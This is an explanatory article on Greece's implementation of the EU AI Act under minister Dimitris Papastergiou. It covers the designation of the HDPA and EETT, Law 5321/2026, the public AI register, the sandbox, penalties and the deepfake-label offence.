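# Dimitris Papastergiou's ministry and Greece's implementation of the EU AI Act

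## What the EU AI Act requires of Greece, and who is responsible

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets duties for the companies and public bodies that build, sell or use AI systems, with stricter duties for riskier systems. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. In Greece, the Ministry of Digital Governance and Artificial Intelligence, led by Dimitris Papastergiou, is responsible for implementing it.

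The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds people and companies in every member state directly. National parliaments do not have to copy it into their own law, as they do with a directive, the other main kind of EU legislation. A Greek employer who used a prohibited AI system in the spring of 2025 was therefore breaking the law, whatever the Greek parliament had done by then. That does not mean anyone in Greece could have acted against that employer under the Act, because each state has to set up its own part of the enforcement. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes a "hybrid enforcement model" in which the European Commission and the member states share the work.

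### What a state has to add

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 70* page requires each state to name at least one market surveillance authority, which polices AI systems on sale or in use, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify them. Both must act independently and impartially, and have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. The Act sets no minimum number of staff, but every two years the state must report to the Commission on the authorities' funding and staffing. A state can name its authorities on time and still have nobody who can understand a model's documentation.

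The next gap is in penalties, for which the Act sets upper limits. For prohibited practices, according to the law firm CMS, the limit is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Within these limits, Greece must set its own rules, including any warnings and non-monetary measures, and take account of what small firms can bear. Without such rules, a supervisor would have at best a doubtful basis for fining anyone.

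A state must also provide a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which a firm can develop and test an AI system for a limited time before selling it. The firm and the authority agree on a plan for what the firm will test and under what conditions. If the system handles personal data, the data protection authority helps supervise. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets several states run a sandbox together and gives them until 2 August 2027 to have one working.

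### Four levels of risk

How much of this framework applies to an AI system depends on its risk level. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* sorts AI systems into four levels.

The Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, and it bans employers from using AI to read the emotions of staff at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. This ban applies from 2 December 2026.

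High-risk systems are legal but subject to strict rules. For example, the provider of a program that ranks job applicants (whoever develops it and puts it on the market under their own name) must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and register it in an EU database. A system can count as high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use among sensitive uses in eight areas, including hiring, or because it serves as a safety component in a product, such as a medical device, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I.

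The main duty for a customer-service chatbot is to inform people that they are talking to a machine. Deepfakes must also be labelled as artificial. All other systems, such as spam filters, carry no specific duties under these rules. While preparing its April 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into this last group. The share may well be lower now that chatbots are in general use.

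### What Brussels supervises itself

General-purpose models are outside the four levels. Many different products can be built on one such model, for instance a large language model, but it becomes an AI "system" only when somebody adds further parts such as a user interface. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models for the whole EU. Greek authorities have no say over how OpenAI or Google meets the duties that apply to the model itself. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

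The Omnibus moved more supervision from national authorities to the AI Office in Brussels. The office now has exclusive charge of most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the very largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems in the first group, including those used in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

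If a Greek authority suspects that the provider of such a system has broken the Act, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which has four months to say whether it will act. A Greek insurer that uses the same chatbot with its customers stays under Greek supervision, because the AI Office's exclusive power covers only providers and users in the provider's corporate group.

### Who can do what

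Five kinds of body with similar names are responsible for the remaining work. Suppose, for example, that a Greek company wants to sell a scanner that uses AI to detect tumours, and that the law on medical devices requires an outside check before sale. An organisation called a notified body carries out this check, testing the scanner and examining its documentation against the Act's requirements.

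The notifying authority oversees certifiers and does not inspect products such as scanners itself. According to the definitions in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an archived copy of the original text, it assesses organisations that want to do these inspections, designates the competent ones, notifies the Commission and the other member states of them, and continues to monitor them. Without a working notifying authority, a state cannot approve its own certifiers under the Act, and its companies may have to look for one abroad.

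Many high-risk systems are never assessed by a notified body. Among the uses in Annex III, the Omnibus involves notified bodies only for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. The maker of a hiring program checks its own product, so the first outsider to examine the program may be the market surveillance authority, after employers have started using it.

That authority has by far the strongest powers of the five. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, it can monitor systems remotely and obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code. It can also demand corrections and impose penalties. Anyone with grounds to think that a company or public office has broken the Act may complain to it. A rejected job applicant, for example, could complain without first proving anything about the software.

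The single point of contact is a market surveillance authority with an extra task but no additional power over companies. When a state splits supervision among several regulators, as it may, the Commission and other countries need one authority to contact. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), in *Single Point of Contact*, describes the role as a central contact for the AI Office and for authorities elsewhere in the EU. Greek requests to the AI Office about a suspected breach also go through the single point of contact.

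Last, an Article 77 body is a public institution, such as an ombudsman or equality body, that already protects fundamental rights under other laws. The Act lets it see the documentation companies must keep under the Act when it needs this for its own mandate. Under the original wording, on the European Commission's *Article 77* page, the body could request the documentation of an Annex III system and had to tell the market surveillance authority about the request. If the documentation did not settle whether someone's rights had been infringed, the body could ask that authority to organise a technical test of the system. It cannot use the Act to fine a company or take a product off the market.

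The Omnibus has since changed where these requests go. A rights body now applies to the market surveillance authority, which must hand over the material without undue delay, obtaining it from the company if necessary. The new text no longer limits the power to the uses in Annex III. But because requests now go through the authority, much will depend on how quickly it responds. The rights body keeps any power it has under other laws to question companies directly.

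### The original calendar

The Act gave states a series of dates. The Omnibus later postponed the high-risk duties, but these were the deadlines against which Greece was working until the summer of 2026:

| Date | What the original Act provided |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2024 | Each state publishes its list of Article 77 bodies |
| 2 February 2025 | The prohibitions start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | States have named their authorities; the rules on penalties and general-purpose models start to apply |
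| 2 August 2026 | Most other duties start to apply, including those for Annex III systems; each state has a sandbox running |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties start for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Act's original prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, the date set by Article 113 and given in *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal*, a notice from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards. The Omnibus left that date unchanged. An English press release from the Hellenic Data Protection Authority (HDPA) wrongly gives it as 2 February 2026.

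From February to August 2025, certain uses of AI were illegal throughout the EU, but member states did not yet have to have an authority that could enforce the bans. In states that missed the August deadline, this gap continued. The Commission can open an infringement procedure against such a state, and the case may go to the EU's Court of Justice.

### Papastergiou's ministry

Papastergiou, a former mayor of Trikala, became minister for digital governance in June 2023. The EU adopted the Act a year later, so all of Greece's first deadlines under it fell during his term.

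The ministry runs much of the Greek state's computing, including the cloud infrastructure that public bodies share, and an online academy that teaches citizens digital skills. It also has the main role in national AI policy, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a country note based on a survey and interviews in 2024. According to the note, an earlier blueprint for AI in Greece by a government advisory committee gave the ministry central coordination and provided for a separate national supervisory authority for AI. Greece later gave the leading supervisory role to the existing HDPA instead.

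The ministry's name has included "Artificial Intelligence" since June 2025. A Special Secretariat for Artificial Intelligence and Data Governance followed in July and leads the national AI strategy and its implementation, according to the Greek chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. Its head, Vasilis Karkatzounis, took part in the negotiations over the AI Act and now coordinates the Act's application in Greece. In *Ειδικός Γραμματέας ΤΝ* (Δούνης, 2026), Karkatzounis says he expects the first phase to focus on mapping AI use and informing people, without mass fines. The secretariat also publishes explanations of the rules, and the HDPA refers readers to the secretariat for guidance on labelling AI-made content.

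The minister proposes the law, the secretariat coordinates, and the authorities investigate. This separation matters more than usual because the ministry also promotes AI in public services, and the authorities will have to check government offices among other users. Other states divide these roles differently. For example, Ireland's contact point on the Commission's list is a minister.

### What Greek law already required

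Greece's Law 4961/2022, on emerging technologies, set rules for AI two years before the EU did. It required public bodies to carry out algorithmic impact assessments, which examine how an AI system may affect people. Employers had to inform staff and applicants when AI influenced recruitment or working conditions. The law also required registers of AI systems and imposed some transparency duties on medium-sized and large companies. Like the AI Act, it did not cover military and national-security systems.

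Greek case law also requires public authorities to explain their decisions, even when a computer produced all or part of them. The Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court, held this in decision 1206/2024. The explanation must cover the main stages of the calculation and the variables used, so that the person concerned can check the result and a judge can review it.

The AI Act takes precedence over Law 4961/2022 where the two conflict, but Greece never formally repealed the older law, and parts of it still applied in the spring of 2026. Chambers cites employers' duty to give notice where a system falls below the high-risk threshold, a duty with no direct equivalent in the Act. Article 2 of the Act leaves room for such a rule by allowing states to keep laws on employers' use of AI that protect workers better than the Act does.

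For sanctions, though, Greece relied on data protection law. In its best-known case, the HDPA fined Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, €20 million in 2022 under the General Data Protection Regulation for unlawfully collecting biometric data from the web. In May 2026, Chambers still described the regulation as Greece's main enforcement tool against harm to personal data from AI.

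## Which Greek bodies oversee AI, and how they were chosen

Greece named its AI oversight bodies in two rounds. In November 2024, the ministry published a list of four existing institutions that protect fundamental rights. The supervisors, which can investigate and fine companies, got their powers only in July 2026, under Law 5321/2026.

### The four rights bodies

The Article 77 list was due on 2 November 2024, and the ministry published it ten days late. According to Homo Digitalis' *List of national authorities protecting fundamental rights*, a summary by a Greek digital rights organisation, it contained these bodies:

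| Body | What it protects | Reach and powers |
|---|---|---|
| Hellenic Data Protection Authority (HDPA) | Personal data | Audits, advises and sanctions public bodies and companies |
| Hellenic Authority for Communication Security and Privacy (ADAE) | Confidentiality of communications | Audits, advises and sanctions public bodies and companies |
| Greek Ombudsman | People's rights in their dealings with the state | Makes recommendations, mostly to public bodies |
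| Greek National Commission for Human Rights | Fundamental rights in general | Makes recommendations to the state |

The Ombudsman can investigate private parties only when someone violates a child's rights or an employer treats men and women unequally. If a private firm's hiring program ranks a woman low, she could therefore turn to the Ombudsman. A man who suspects that a bank's program refused him a loan because of his nationality would probably do better to go to the HDPA.

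Homo Digitalis broadly approved of the choice. In an October 2024 study, it had already recommended three of the four for a related task, overseeing assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights. It worried about how the four would work together. Two can impose sanctions but cover a narrow subject, while the other two know the whole field of rights and mostly deal with the state. Homo Digitalis wanted detailed procedures for handling complaints so that none would get lost between the four bodies. In a post about the list, it also pointed out that the more important obligation, naming the supervisors, still lay ahead.

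The four bodies' new powers under the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. The EU had published the Digital Omnibus on AI on 24 July, according to TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 1 Aug 2026* (2026). Under the Omnibus, the four bodies request documentation through the market surveillance authority.

For hiring, benefits and the other uses in Annex III, Greece's market surveillance authority is the HDPA, which is also one of the four rights bodies. The Ombudsman, ADAE and the Human Rights Commission must go through the HDPA to request documentation, while the HDPA in effect makes its requests to itself. There is little to request for now, because most of the relevant documentation comes from the duties on high-risk systems, which the Omnibus postponed.

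### A missed deadline

Greece should have named its supervisors by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) surveyed what the 27 member states had made public by 23 July. Fourteen had at least a draft design, although Bulgaria's came from a minor party and Germany's was unofficial. Greece was among the 13 that had announced nothing, and one of eight for which Pinto found no sign of a draft law.

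Only Denmark and Lithuania had designated their authorities in law on time, so Greece's delay was normal. In France, ministries and regulators reportedly spent months arguing over who would get which powers. But an authority has trouble recruiting and reorganising for a job it does not yet formally have. The HDPA received its mandate in July 2026, only weeks before the Act's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August.

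Greece has a good claim to having started its framework early. Homo Digitalis counted it among six countries that published their Article 77 list on time or nearly on time, along with Ireland, Malta, Poland, Portugal and Spain. Italy still had no list in August 2025.

Greece started early but then fell behind. Ireland had named 15 authorities by September 2025, ten months before the Greek law. In April 2026 the European Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight states, three of them still awaiting a final national decision, and none for Greece. Of the six countries that were prompt with their Article 77 lists, only Ireland had a settled contact point. Poland's government had adopted its AI bill only on 31 March, according to a letter to parliament from UODO, the Polish data protection authority.

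The Commission's list is an imperfect measure, because Denmark's entry was also blank even though Denmark had passed its law in time. Denmark and the five states with settled entries (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) make at least six states ahead of Greece. Greece may well have finished before many of the other twenty, but "among the first" overstates its progress on anything beyond the Article 77 list.

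### What the HDPA and the EETT do

Law 5321/2026 gave most of the work to the Hellenic Data Protection Authority (HDPA) rather than creating a new regulator. The HDPA became the market surveillance authority for AI systems that the Act prohibits, systems with a use listed in Annex III, and systems subject to transparency requirements, such as chatbots and deepfake generators. It is also Greece's single point of contact.

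People send complaints about AI systems to the HDPA, even when another authority will handle them. The Economic and Social Committee, a state advisory body that represents employers, workers and other interests, described the procedure in its July 2026 opinion on the draft law. The draft allowed 30 days to decide which authority was responsible and 60 days for that authority to assess the complaint. If the responsible authority did nothing, the HDPA could give it 10 more days and then take over the case.

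That last step may not survive a court challenge. In its report of 15 July 2026, the Scientific Service of the Greek Parliament, whose lawyers review bills, doubted that the AI Act allows a case to move from one supervisor to another, because Article 85, the Act's provision on complaints, does not mention such a transfer. The rule is clearly useful to complainants, though, since without it a ministry could leave a complaint unaddressed.

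The HDPA also acts as a notified body, a role that fits awkwardly with its others. It certifies high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration and asylum authorities. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can require an outside check, so a typical case would be police face recognition software.

Keeping this work away from private certifiers prevents them from seeing sensitive details of police systems. But the HDPA may later have to investigate a system it approved. If that system misidentifies people, the HDPA will be examining its own judgement as well as the police's conduct.

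The Hellenic Telecommunications and Post Commission (EETT) is the notifying authority. When it assesses would-be certifiers, it accepts certificates from Greece's national accreditation system as evidence that they meet the requirements, which makes applying easier for certifiers with a good record in other fields. Greece has a single notifying authority, as did nine of the 14 states in Pinto's survey. The number of market surveillance authorities in those 14 states ranged from one to 13.

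The EETT also hosts the new AI Coordination and Expertise Centre. PwC's *New national framework for the implementation of the AI Act in Greece* says the centre supports and trains the authorities and gives them technical guidance. It can bring in outside experts, and it helps small firms and start-ups with the rules. The Economic and Social Committee feared that the centre would become a secretariat, because the draft gave it no budget of its own and no power to take decisions or even issue technical instructions.

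### The authorities that the bill did not name

When AI is part of a regulated product, such as a toy, a lift or a medical device, the authority that already supervises the product under EU safety law becomes the market surveillance authority for the AI inside it. This makes sense, since inspectors who know lifts should examine a lift's control software.

But the bill did not name these authorities. It referred to the list of EU laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I, so readers had to work out which Greek body enforces each one. The Economic and Social Committee mentioned the ministries of development, health, shipping and transport, and the National Organisation for Medicines, as likely candidates.

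The Scientific Service warned that a company fined under the law by one of these authorities could argue in court that the wrong authority had imposed the fine. If the court agreed, it would annul the fine. The Economic and Social Committee had raised the same objection to the consultation draft, so the ministry had some warning. On the day of the Scientific Service's report, the parliamentary committee handling the bill recommended that parliament pass it unchanged.

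The HDPA must keep a public list of the sectoral authorities, which should help people find out whom to contact. The list would help less in a lawsuit, because a regulator's list cannot give a ministry powers that the law does not.

The bill was even less clear about Section B of the same annex, which covers products including cars, trains and aircraft. It named no supervisor for AI in those products, and the Scientific Service took this to mean that the HDPA would supervise it, unless the government had intended something else. The government probably had, since supervising systems such as autopilots is far from the HDPA's work on data protection.

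The bill gives no supervisory role to several regulators, including the Labour Inspectorate, the Bank of Greece, the Competition Commission and the National Cybersecurity Authority. If they come across a high-risk system listed in Annex III, they must tell the HDPA without delay. The Economic and Social Committee objected that this reduces them to sources of information. A labour inspector who discovers that a supermarket chain uses AI to rate its cashiers can still apply labour law, but must leave enforcement of the AI Act to the HDPA.

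### Should a data protection authority lead?

The government's explanatory report on the bill, which the Scientific Service quotes, gives several reasons for choosing the HDPA. The Greek constitution protects the HDPA's independence. The HDPA already enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and since 2024 it has also had some duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The EU also chose a data protection authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor, to oversee its own institutions' use of AI.

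Independence seems the strongest of these reasons. The HDPA will have to investigate ministries, municipalities and the police, and a department under a minister could hardly do that credibly. Article 74 of the Act also requires AI in law enforcement, border control and the courts to be overseen by either a data protection authority or a body with equivalent independence.

Having one authority enforce both the GDPR and the AI Act can also have advantages. Most AI systems that judge people process personal data, so the same hiring program can break both laws at once. Mazur (2026), in *The role of data protection authorities in the enforcement regime*, discusses how to prevent contradictory decisions under the two laws, and suggests requiring data protection authorities and the EU's AI Office to notify each other of cases involving general-purpose AI. In Greece, one authority can check an ordinary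 Annex III system under both laws in the same investigation.

The Economic and Social Committee accepted much of this. It opposed creating a new AI authority because the deadlines were already close and the new body would have had no staff, office or experience. It also agreed that the main dangers of many high-risk systems are discrimination, opacity and lost privacy, which are familiar to the HDPA.

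Yet the Committee doubted that the HDPA could do the whole job. Market surveillance traditionally means taking samples, inspecting factories, recalling products and working with customs officers, and the HDPA has done little of that. According to the Committee, it also lacks the data scientists, engineers and economists needed to analyse a complex AI system. The Committee viewed the EETT much more favourably, praising its resources and its long experience of licensing and inspection. Leonidas Kanellos, one of the experts who worked on the opinion, is a former president of the EETT.

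The objection about factories and recalls is somewhat weaker in the Greek design, because product regulators still oversee products. The systems left to the HDPA are mostly software that sorts, scores or identifies people. The shortage of technical staff is a more serious problem, because the HDPA will have to test that software. A lawyer can establish that benefits software lacks the required documentation, but finding out whether it penalises single parents takes someone who can run it on thousands of test cases and interpret the results.

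The Committee also proposed a national supervisory council to settle disputes between regulators. All of them would sit on it, and rules would set out who takes the final decision. By the Committee's count, EU states use three models. Germany, France and Ireland spread supervision over many regulators, while Spain, Cyprus and Poland concentrate it in one body. Greece, Portugal, Malta and others use a mixed model, in which a central authority works with sectoral ones. The mixed model depends most on cooperation between authorities, and the Committee said Greek authorities have no culture of cooperating.

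### Staff and money

The HDPA already had a heavy workload before it took on AI. It received about 10,000 complaints and reports between 2018 and 2025 and issued about 7,000 decisions, according to the Economic and Social Committee, which called it understaffed. For the first two years, the draft law relied largely on civil servants transferring from other public bodies to cover the new work. The Committee thought it extremely doubtful that these transfers would bring in the right skills. Data scientists are scarce in the Greek civil service, and ministries that employ them will be reluctant to release them.

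The State General Accounting Office, which estimates the cost of every government bill, expected the HDPA and the sectoral authorities to spend more but did not say how much. It wrote that the cost of the HDPA's complaints system, the EETT's centre and its regulatory sandbox would depend on actual circumstances.

The same report gives precise estimates for other parts of the bill, such as €59,200 a year before VAT for a web platform for disabled parking spaces and about €5.9 million for eighty new posts at the land registry. The ministry could evidently estimate costs where it had decided what to buy or whom to hire, but it seems not to have made those decisions for AI supervision by July 2026.

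### A complaint about a benefit

A made-up case shows how the bodies' roles relate. In December 2026, a municipality uses a program from a Greek software company to rank applications for a housing allowance. A woman near the bottom of the ranking suspects that the program ranked her lower because she is a single mother.

She sends a complaint to the HDPA, which first has to decide who is responsible. The Economic and Social Committee thought responsibility for benefit systems was unclear, and named the finance ministry, the public employment service and the Labour Inspectorate as possible alternatives. The bill seems clearer, because deciding who gets public benefits is an Annex III use and the HDPA oversees Annex III uses.

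In December 2026 the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply, so the HDPA cannot use the Act to penalise the company for poor documentation or the municipality for weak human oversight. It can check whether the program amounts to prohibited social scoring, for instance because it lowers people's rank for unrelated behaviour on social media. It can also use its older GDPR powers to find out what data about her the program used and whether the municipality was allowed to use it. At this stage, the GDPR is probably more useful to her than the AI Act.

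Once the high-risk duties apply, the HDPA can demand the company's documentation and training data, order it to correct the program, and impose penalties. The bill's penalties also cover public bodies such as the municipality.

The woman may also go to the Ombudsman, because her dispute is with a public body. Under Article 77, the Ombudsman asks the HDPA for the program's documentation, and the HDPA obtains it from the company if necessary. If the documents list the factors in the ranking but do not show how much family status matters, the Ombudsman can ask the HDPA to organise a test, such as running the same applications twice and changing only the number of parents in the household. If single parents drop in the ranking, the Ombudsman has good evidence for recommending that the municipality reassess the applications, but it cannot impose a fine under the Act.

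The other bodies have little to do in this case. The Human Rights Commission might advise the government on the wider issue of AI in welfare offices. ADAE would be involved only if the program had used people's calls or messages. The EETT has no certifier to oversee, because the maker of a benefits program checks its own product. The HDPA could still ask the EETT's centre for technical help with the test.

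None of them can grant her the allowance. To get it, she has to challenge the municipality's decision, first with the administration and then, if necessary, in court. There she can rely on the Council of State's ruling that authorities must explain decisions made by computer. The Economic and Social Committee wanted the law to add a special appeal for such cases, with mandatory human review when the system has made a mistake.

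## The 2026 law and the minister's case for it

The ministry published a draft of Law 5321/2026 on 21 June 2026, and Parliament passed the bill 25 days later, on 16 July. The law appeared in the Government Gazette on 20 July, according to the Hellenic DPA's *Artificial intelligence* page. It names supervisors, requires public bodies to declare their AI systems, gives firms a supervised place to test theirs, sets penalties, and makes it a crime to remove the label from a deepfake. Papastergiou defended it as "innovation with regulation".

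### From consultation to vote

On 2 July 2025 the ministry held a first consultation forum on applying the AI Act in Greece, for which Homo Digitalis (2025) sent written positions on AI in the public sector. The draft law followed on a Sunday night in June 2026. Comments closed at 9:00 on Monday 6 July, according to To Vima (2026).

The Economic and Social Committee objected that two weeks was too short for such a complex subject. Its founding law gives it 30 to 45 days for an opinion, or 15 in extremely urgent cases. The Committee found no claim of urgency in the draft or the accompanying letters. It also wanted an extra week whenever a government brings a revised bill to Parliament.

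The ministry had reason to hurry because Greece was already eleven months late in naming its supervisors. But it had let most of a year pass since its own forum.

The parliamentary committee on public administration and justice held its first sitting on 9 July, three days after the consultation closed. That left the ministry very little time to read the comments or act on them. Twelve outside witnesses spoke, according to the committee's report. Three came from the HDPA, and one each from the EETT, the National Commission for Human Rights, a research centre, a business association and a union of telecoms and IT workers. The other four represented the land registry, its staff and the lawyers of Rhodes, presumably because the same bill changed the rules for land registry offices.

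No opposition party supported the bill in committee. The Communist Party and Plefsi Eleftherias (Course of Freedom) voted against it. The minority's rapporteur, Apostolos Panas, and the speakers for SYRIZA, Greek Solution and Niki reserved their positions for the plenary, so the report does not show how their parties voted on 16 July. It gives no reasons for any of these positions.

The bill grew from 42 articles in the consultation to 49 when the committee finished on 15 July and 58 when the plenary passed it a day later. Most of the nine articles added after the committee stage have nothing to do with AI, such as those funding the redevelopment of Thessaloniki's trade fair and correcting the local government code. But one covers the use of AI to evaluate and manage state aid schemes. Neither the Economic and Social Committee nor Parliament's Scientific Service had seen that article when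 they wrote their opinions.

Two earlier changes to the AI part came between the consultation and either the end of the committee stage or the vote. The ministry's draft, as the Economic and Social Committee summarised it, contained no deepfake offence, so the public had no chance to comment on an offence punishable by prison. The deadline for public bodies to declare the AI systems they already used also moved, from 31 October 2026 in the draft to 31 December 2026 in the final law.

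The Scientific Service had less influence. Its report of 15 July criticised six articles of the AI part, but the Hellenic Parliament passed the law the next day without fixing any of the problems. The law still does not name the authorities that supervise AI in regulated products, and the HDPA can still take complaints away from them if they are slow. The HDPA had also asked the ministry to stop using an acronym that the HDPA dropped in 2020, but the law uses it throughout.

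### What the Act required and what Greece chose

Greece had to legislate on most of these matters, but the Act left it a good deal of choice about how.

| Provision | What the Act requires | What Greece decided |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Public bodies enter most Annex III systems they use in an EU database | Public bodies declare every AI system they use to the ministry |
| Sandbox | At least one, alone or shared with other states | One at the EETT, which runs it with the HDPA |
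| Testing in real conditions | Approval from the authority; 30 days of silence count as approval unless national law rules this out | Written permission only |
| Fines | Penalties within EU ceilings; each state decides how far to fine public bodies | Authorities can fine companies and public bodies |
| Publication | No general duty to name offenders | Authorities publish the sanction and the offender's name |
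| Appeal | An effective remedy in court | Annulment proceedings at the Council of State |
| Deepfake labels | Providers and professional users must label content | Prison and a fine for anyone who removes a label |

Greece also extended its whistleblower law to breaches of the AI Act. An engineer who reports that an employer's product breaks the Act can therefore claim the same protection as someone who reports a breach of data protection law.

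### The register of public AI systems

A tax office that wants to use AI to choose which businesses to audit must send a declaration to the Special Secretariat for AI, part of Papastergiou's ministry, before it switches the system on. The declaration covers eleven points. The office has to state what problem the system addresses, what public interest it serves, what data it uses, what it can do technically, and which decisions it makes or supports. It must describe the risks to people's rights, especially for ethnic, social and age groups and for people with disabilities. It also has to classify the system under the AI Act, justify the classification, and list the system's safeguards and any impact assessments the law requires.

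In central government, each body's data officer files the declaration. Elsewhere, it is filed by the head of the IT department, who should be able to describe the software but may know little about discrimination.

The register is much broader than the EU database because the law makes no distinction by risk. It covers a municipality's AI spam filter as well as the tax office's system. Officials therefore can't avoid registering a system by classifying it as harmless, but important entries could be harder to find among trivial ones.

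The larger doubt is over who can read the register. The Scientific Service asked whether it was public, and suggested that citizens might have access to all entries or only to those on high-risk systems. The final law does not specify who has access. It only lets the ministry's AI Observatory, which tracks the national AI strategy, use the register for reports that it must publish. PwC expects the register to improve transparency and accountability substantially. If only officials can read it, the main benefit will be that the government knows which AI systems its own offices use, and a business owner would still be unable to look up whether an AI system had picked her for an audit.

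The law also sets no specific penalty for an office that declares nothing. The HDPA can probably order the office to comply and impose periodic payments if it refuses. An immediate fine looks doubtful, because the law bases its fines on Article 99 of the Act, which covers breaches of the Act, not a failure to declare in a Greek register.

### Testing before sale

The sandbox is the law's main form of support for firms. The EETT issues a call for applications that sets the deadline, scoring criteria, number of places and fees. Under the Act, small firms and start-ups get priority and pay little or nothing. Three outside bodies may cooperate with the sandbox: a centre for defence innovation, the state's Pharos AI Factory, and the European Digital Innovation Hubs, which help firms adopt digital technology.

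According to the Scientific Service, the authorities do not fine a firm in the sandbox for breaking the AI Act if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection from fines extends to other EU rules, such as data protection, if the authorities responsible for them took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance. It does not cover claims for damages, so a patient harmed by a triage program during a test can still sue.

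Since this protection is valuable, the Scientific Service expected many applications and suggested a procedure for rejected firms to object, but the law does not include one. A rejected start-up can ask the Council of State to annul the decision, but the call it applied to could easily end before the court rules.

The Act also lets firms test high-risk systems in real conditions outside the sandbox, for example by trying out a hiring program with a few employers. PwC says this makes the framework more flexible, but Greece allows less flexibility than the Act's default rule. Under that rule, a firm that hears nothing for 30 days may start its test. In Greece, it has to wait for written permission, however long that takes. This is safer for the people in the test, since no test can start without an official's approval, but staff shortages at the HDPA could cause costly delays for firms.

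### Fines, names and appeals

The authorities can issue warnings, reprimands and orders to comply, and they can impose the fines in Article 99 of the Act. The ceilings depend on the breach:

| Breach | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other duties, including transparency | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

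The higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower to small ones. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million that fails to label its deepfakes therefore risks a fine of at most €60,000.

If a company ignores an order, the authority can add periodic payments of up to 2% of its average daily worldwide turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 million, the maximum would be €2,000, presumably for each day of delay. The payments stop once the company proves it has complied.

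Public bodies face the same measures, and the law sets no separate ceiling on their fines. A ministry has no turnover, so the fixed amounts are presumably its limit, in theory €35 million for a prohibited practice. Fines imposed by the HDPA go to the state budget, so fining a ministry largely moves money from one part of the state to another. A fine would hurt a municipality or a public hospital more, since they would pay it from their own budgets.

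For ministries, publicity may well be a stronger deterrent than the fine. An authority that imposes a sanction must publish the decision on its website, identifying the offender and the nature of the breach. It can also charge the offender for the entire investigation, including the cost of testing the system. For a small firm with a complicated product, that could add substantially to the fine.

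The law gives firms some ways to reduce a penalty. The authority may take into account whether a company trained its staff properly in AI, and the HDPA can set up a settlement procedure in which admitting the breach counts in the company's favour.

Anyone who receives a sanction can ask the Council of State to annul it. In these cases the court generally examines whether the decision was lawful and does not set a new fine.

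### Prison for removing a label

Article 23 of the law makes it a crime to remove the machine-readable marks that AI providers must put in synthetic content, or to interfere with the technology that adds them. It is also a crime to remove or obstruct a notice that content is a deepfake or otherwise artificial. The penalty is imprisonment and a fine, unless another law provides for a heavier one. The article sets no minimum or maximum, so the general limits of the criminal code apply.

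The heading mentions only deepfakes, but the offence is wider. The marks also appear in harmless synthetic images, such as an invented landscape, and the article requires neither intent to deceive nor damage. A designer who deliberately strips the hidden data from such an image to shrink the file seems to fall within its wording. Prosecutors will probably ignore such cases, but a consultation would have been a good time to raise the problem.

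In another respect the offence is narrow, because it applies to people who remove a label and not to those who never add one. A company that publishes an unlabelled deepfake risks an administrative fine under the Act. But a private individual who makes one with a tool that adds no marks has removed nothing, and the Act's labelling duty does not cover purely personal use. Article 23 therefore does not cover what is probably the easiest way to make a deceptive deepfake, although other criminal laws may apply, for instance if the video is defamatory.

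### "Innovation with regulation"

In July 2026, Papastergiou told Parliament that Greece did not have to choose between innovation and regulation, and that it needed clear rules to protect citizens' rights while letting innovation develop safely (Carassava, *Greek Parliament Passes AI Regulation Law*). He presented the law as part of a wider national strategy that included the Daedalus supercomputer, which was due to start soon in Lavrio, and partnerships with the French AI developer Mistral and the voice company ElevenLabs.

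The argument is strongest for a firm whose product falls clearly under the HDPA. A start-up that sells hiring software knows which authority supervises it and can get advice from the EETT's centre. If it wins a place in the sandbox, it can find its mistakes without paying a fine for them. Smaller firms also have lighter documentation duties, though these come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, not from the Greek law.

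The law also relieved firms of some older duties by repealing the AI chapter of Law 4961/2022. The repeal seems to have ended employers' duty to tell staff and applicants about AI in recruitment or working conditions, since the new law contains no replacement. The AI Act has a similar duty for high-risk systems, but the Omnibus postponed it. Until it applies, a job applicant in Greece has to rely mainly on data protection law to find out that a program ranked her. This makes compliance simpler for employers, but it is hard to reconcile with the minister's promise to protect citizens' rights.

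The promise of clear rules is much weaker for makers of regulated products, because the law does not name their supervisors. A manufacturer can probably guess that its usual regulator is in charge, but it should know for certain who can fine it.

Greece often chose the stricter option for firms where the Act gave it a choice. The Act did not oblige it to require written permission for tests, name offenders, or make labelling violations punishable by prison. Some of these choices are easy to defend. Publishing sanctions, for example, helps customers avoid certain products and helps other firms understand how the authority interprets the rules. But these choices add regulation rather than room for innovation, and the sandbox has to offset much of that.

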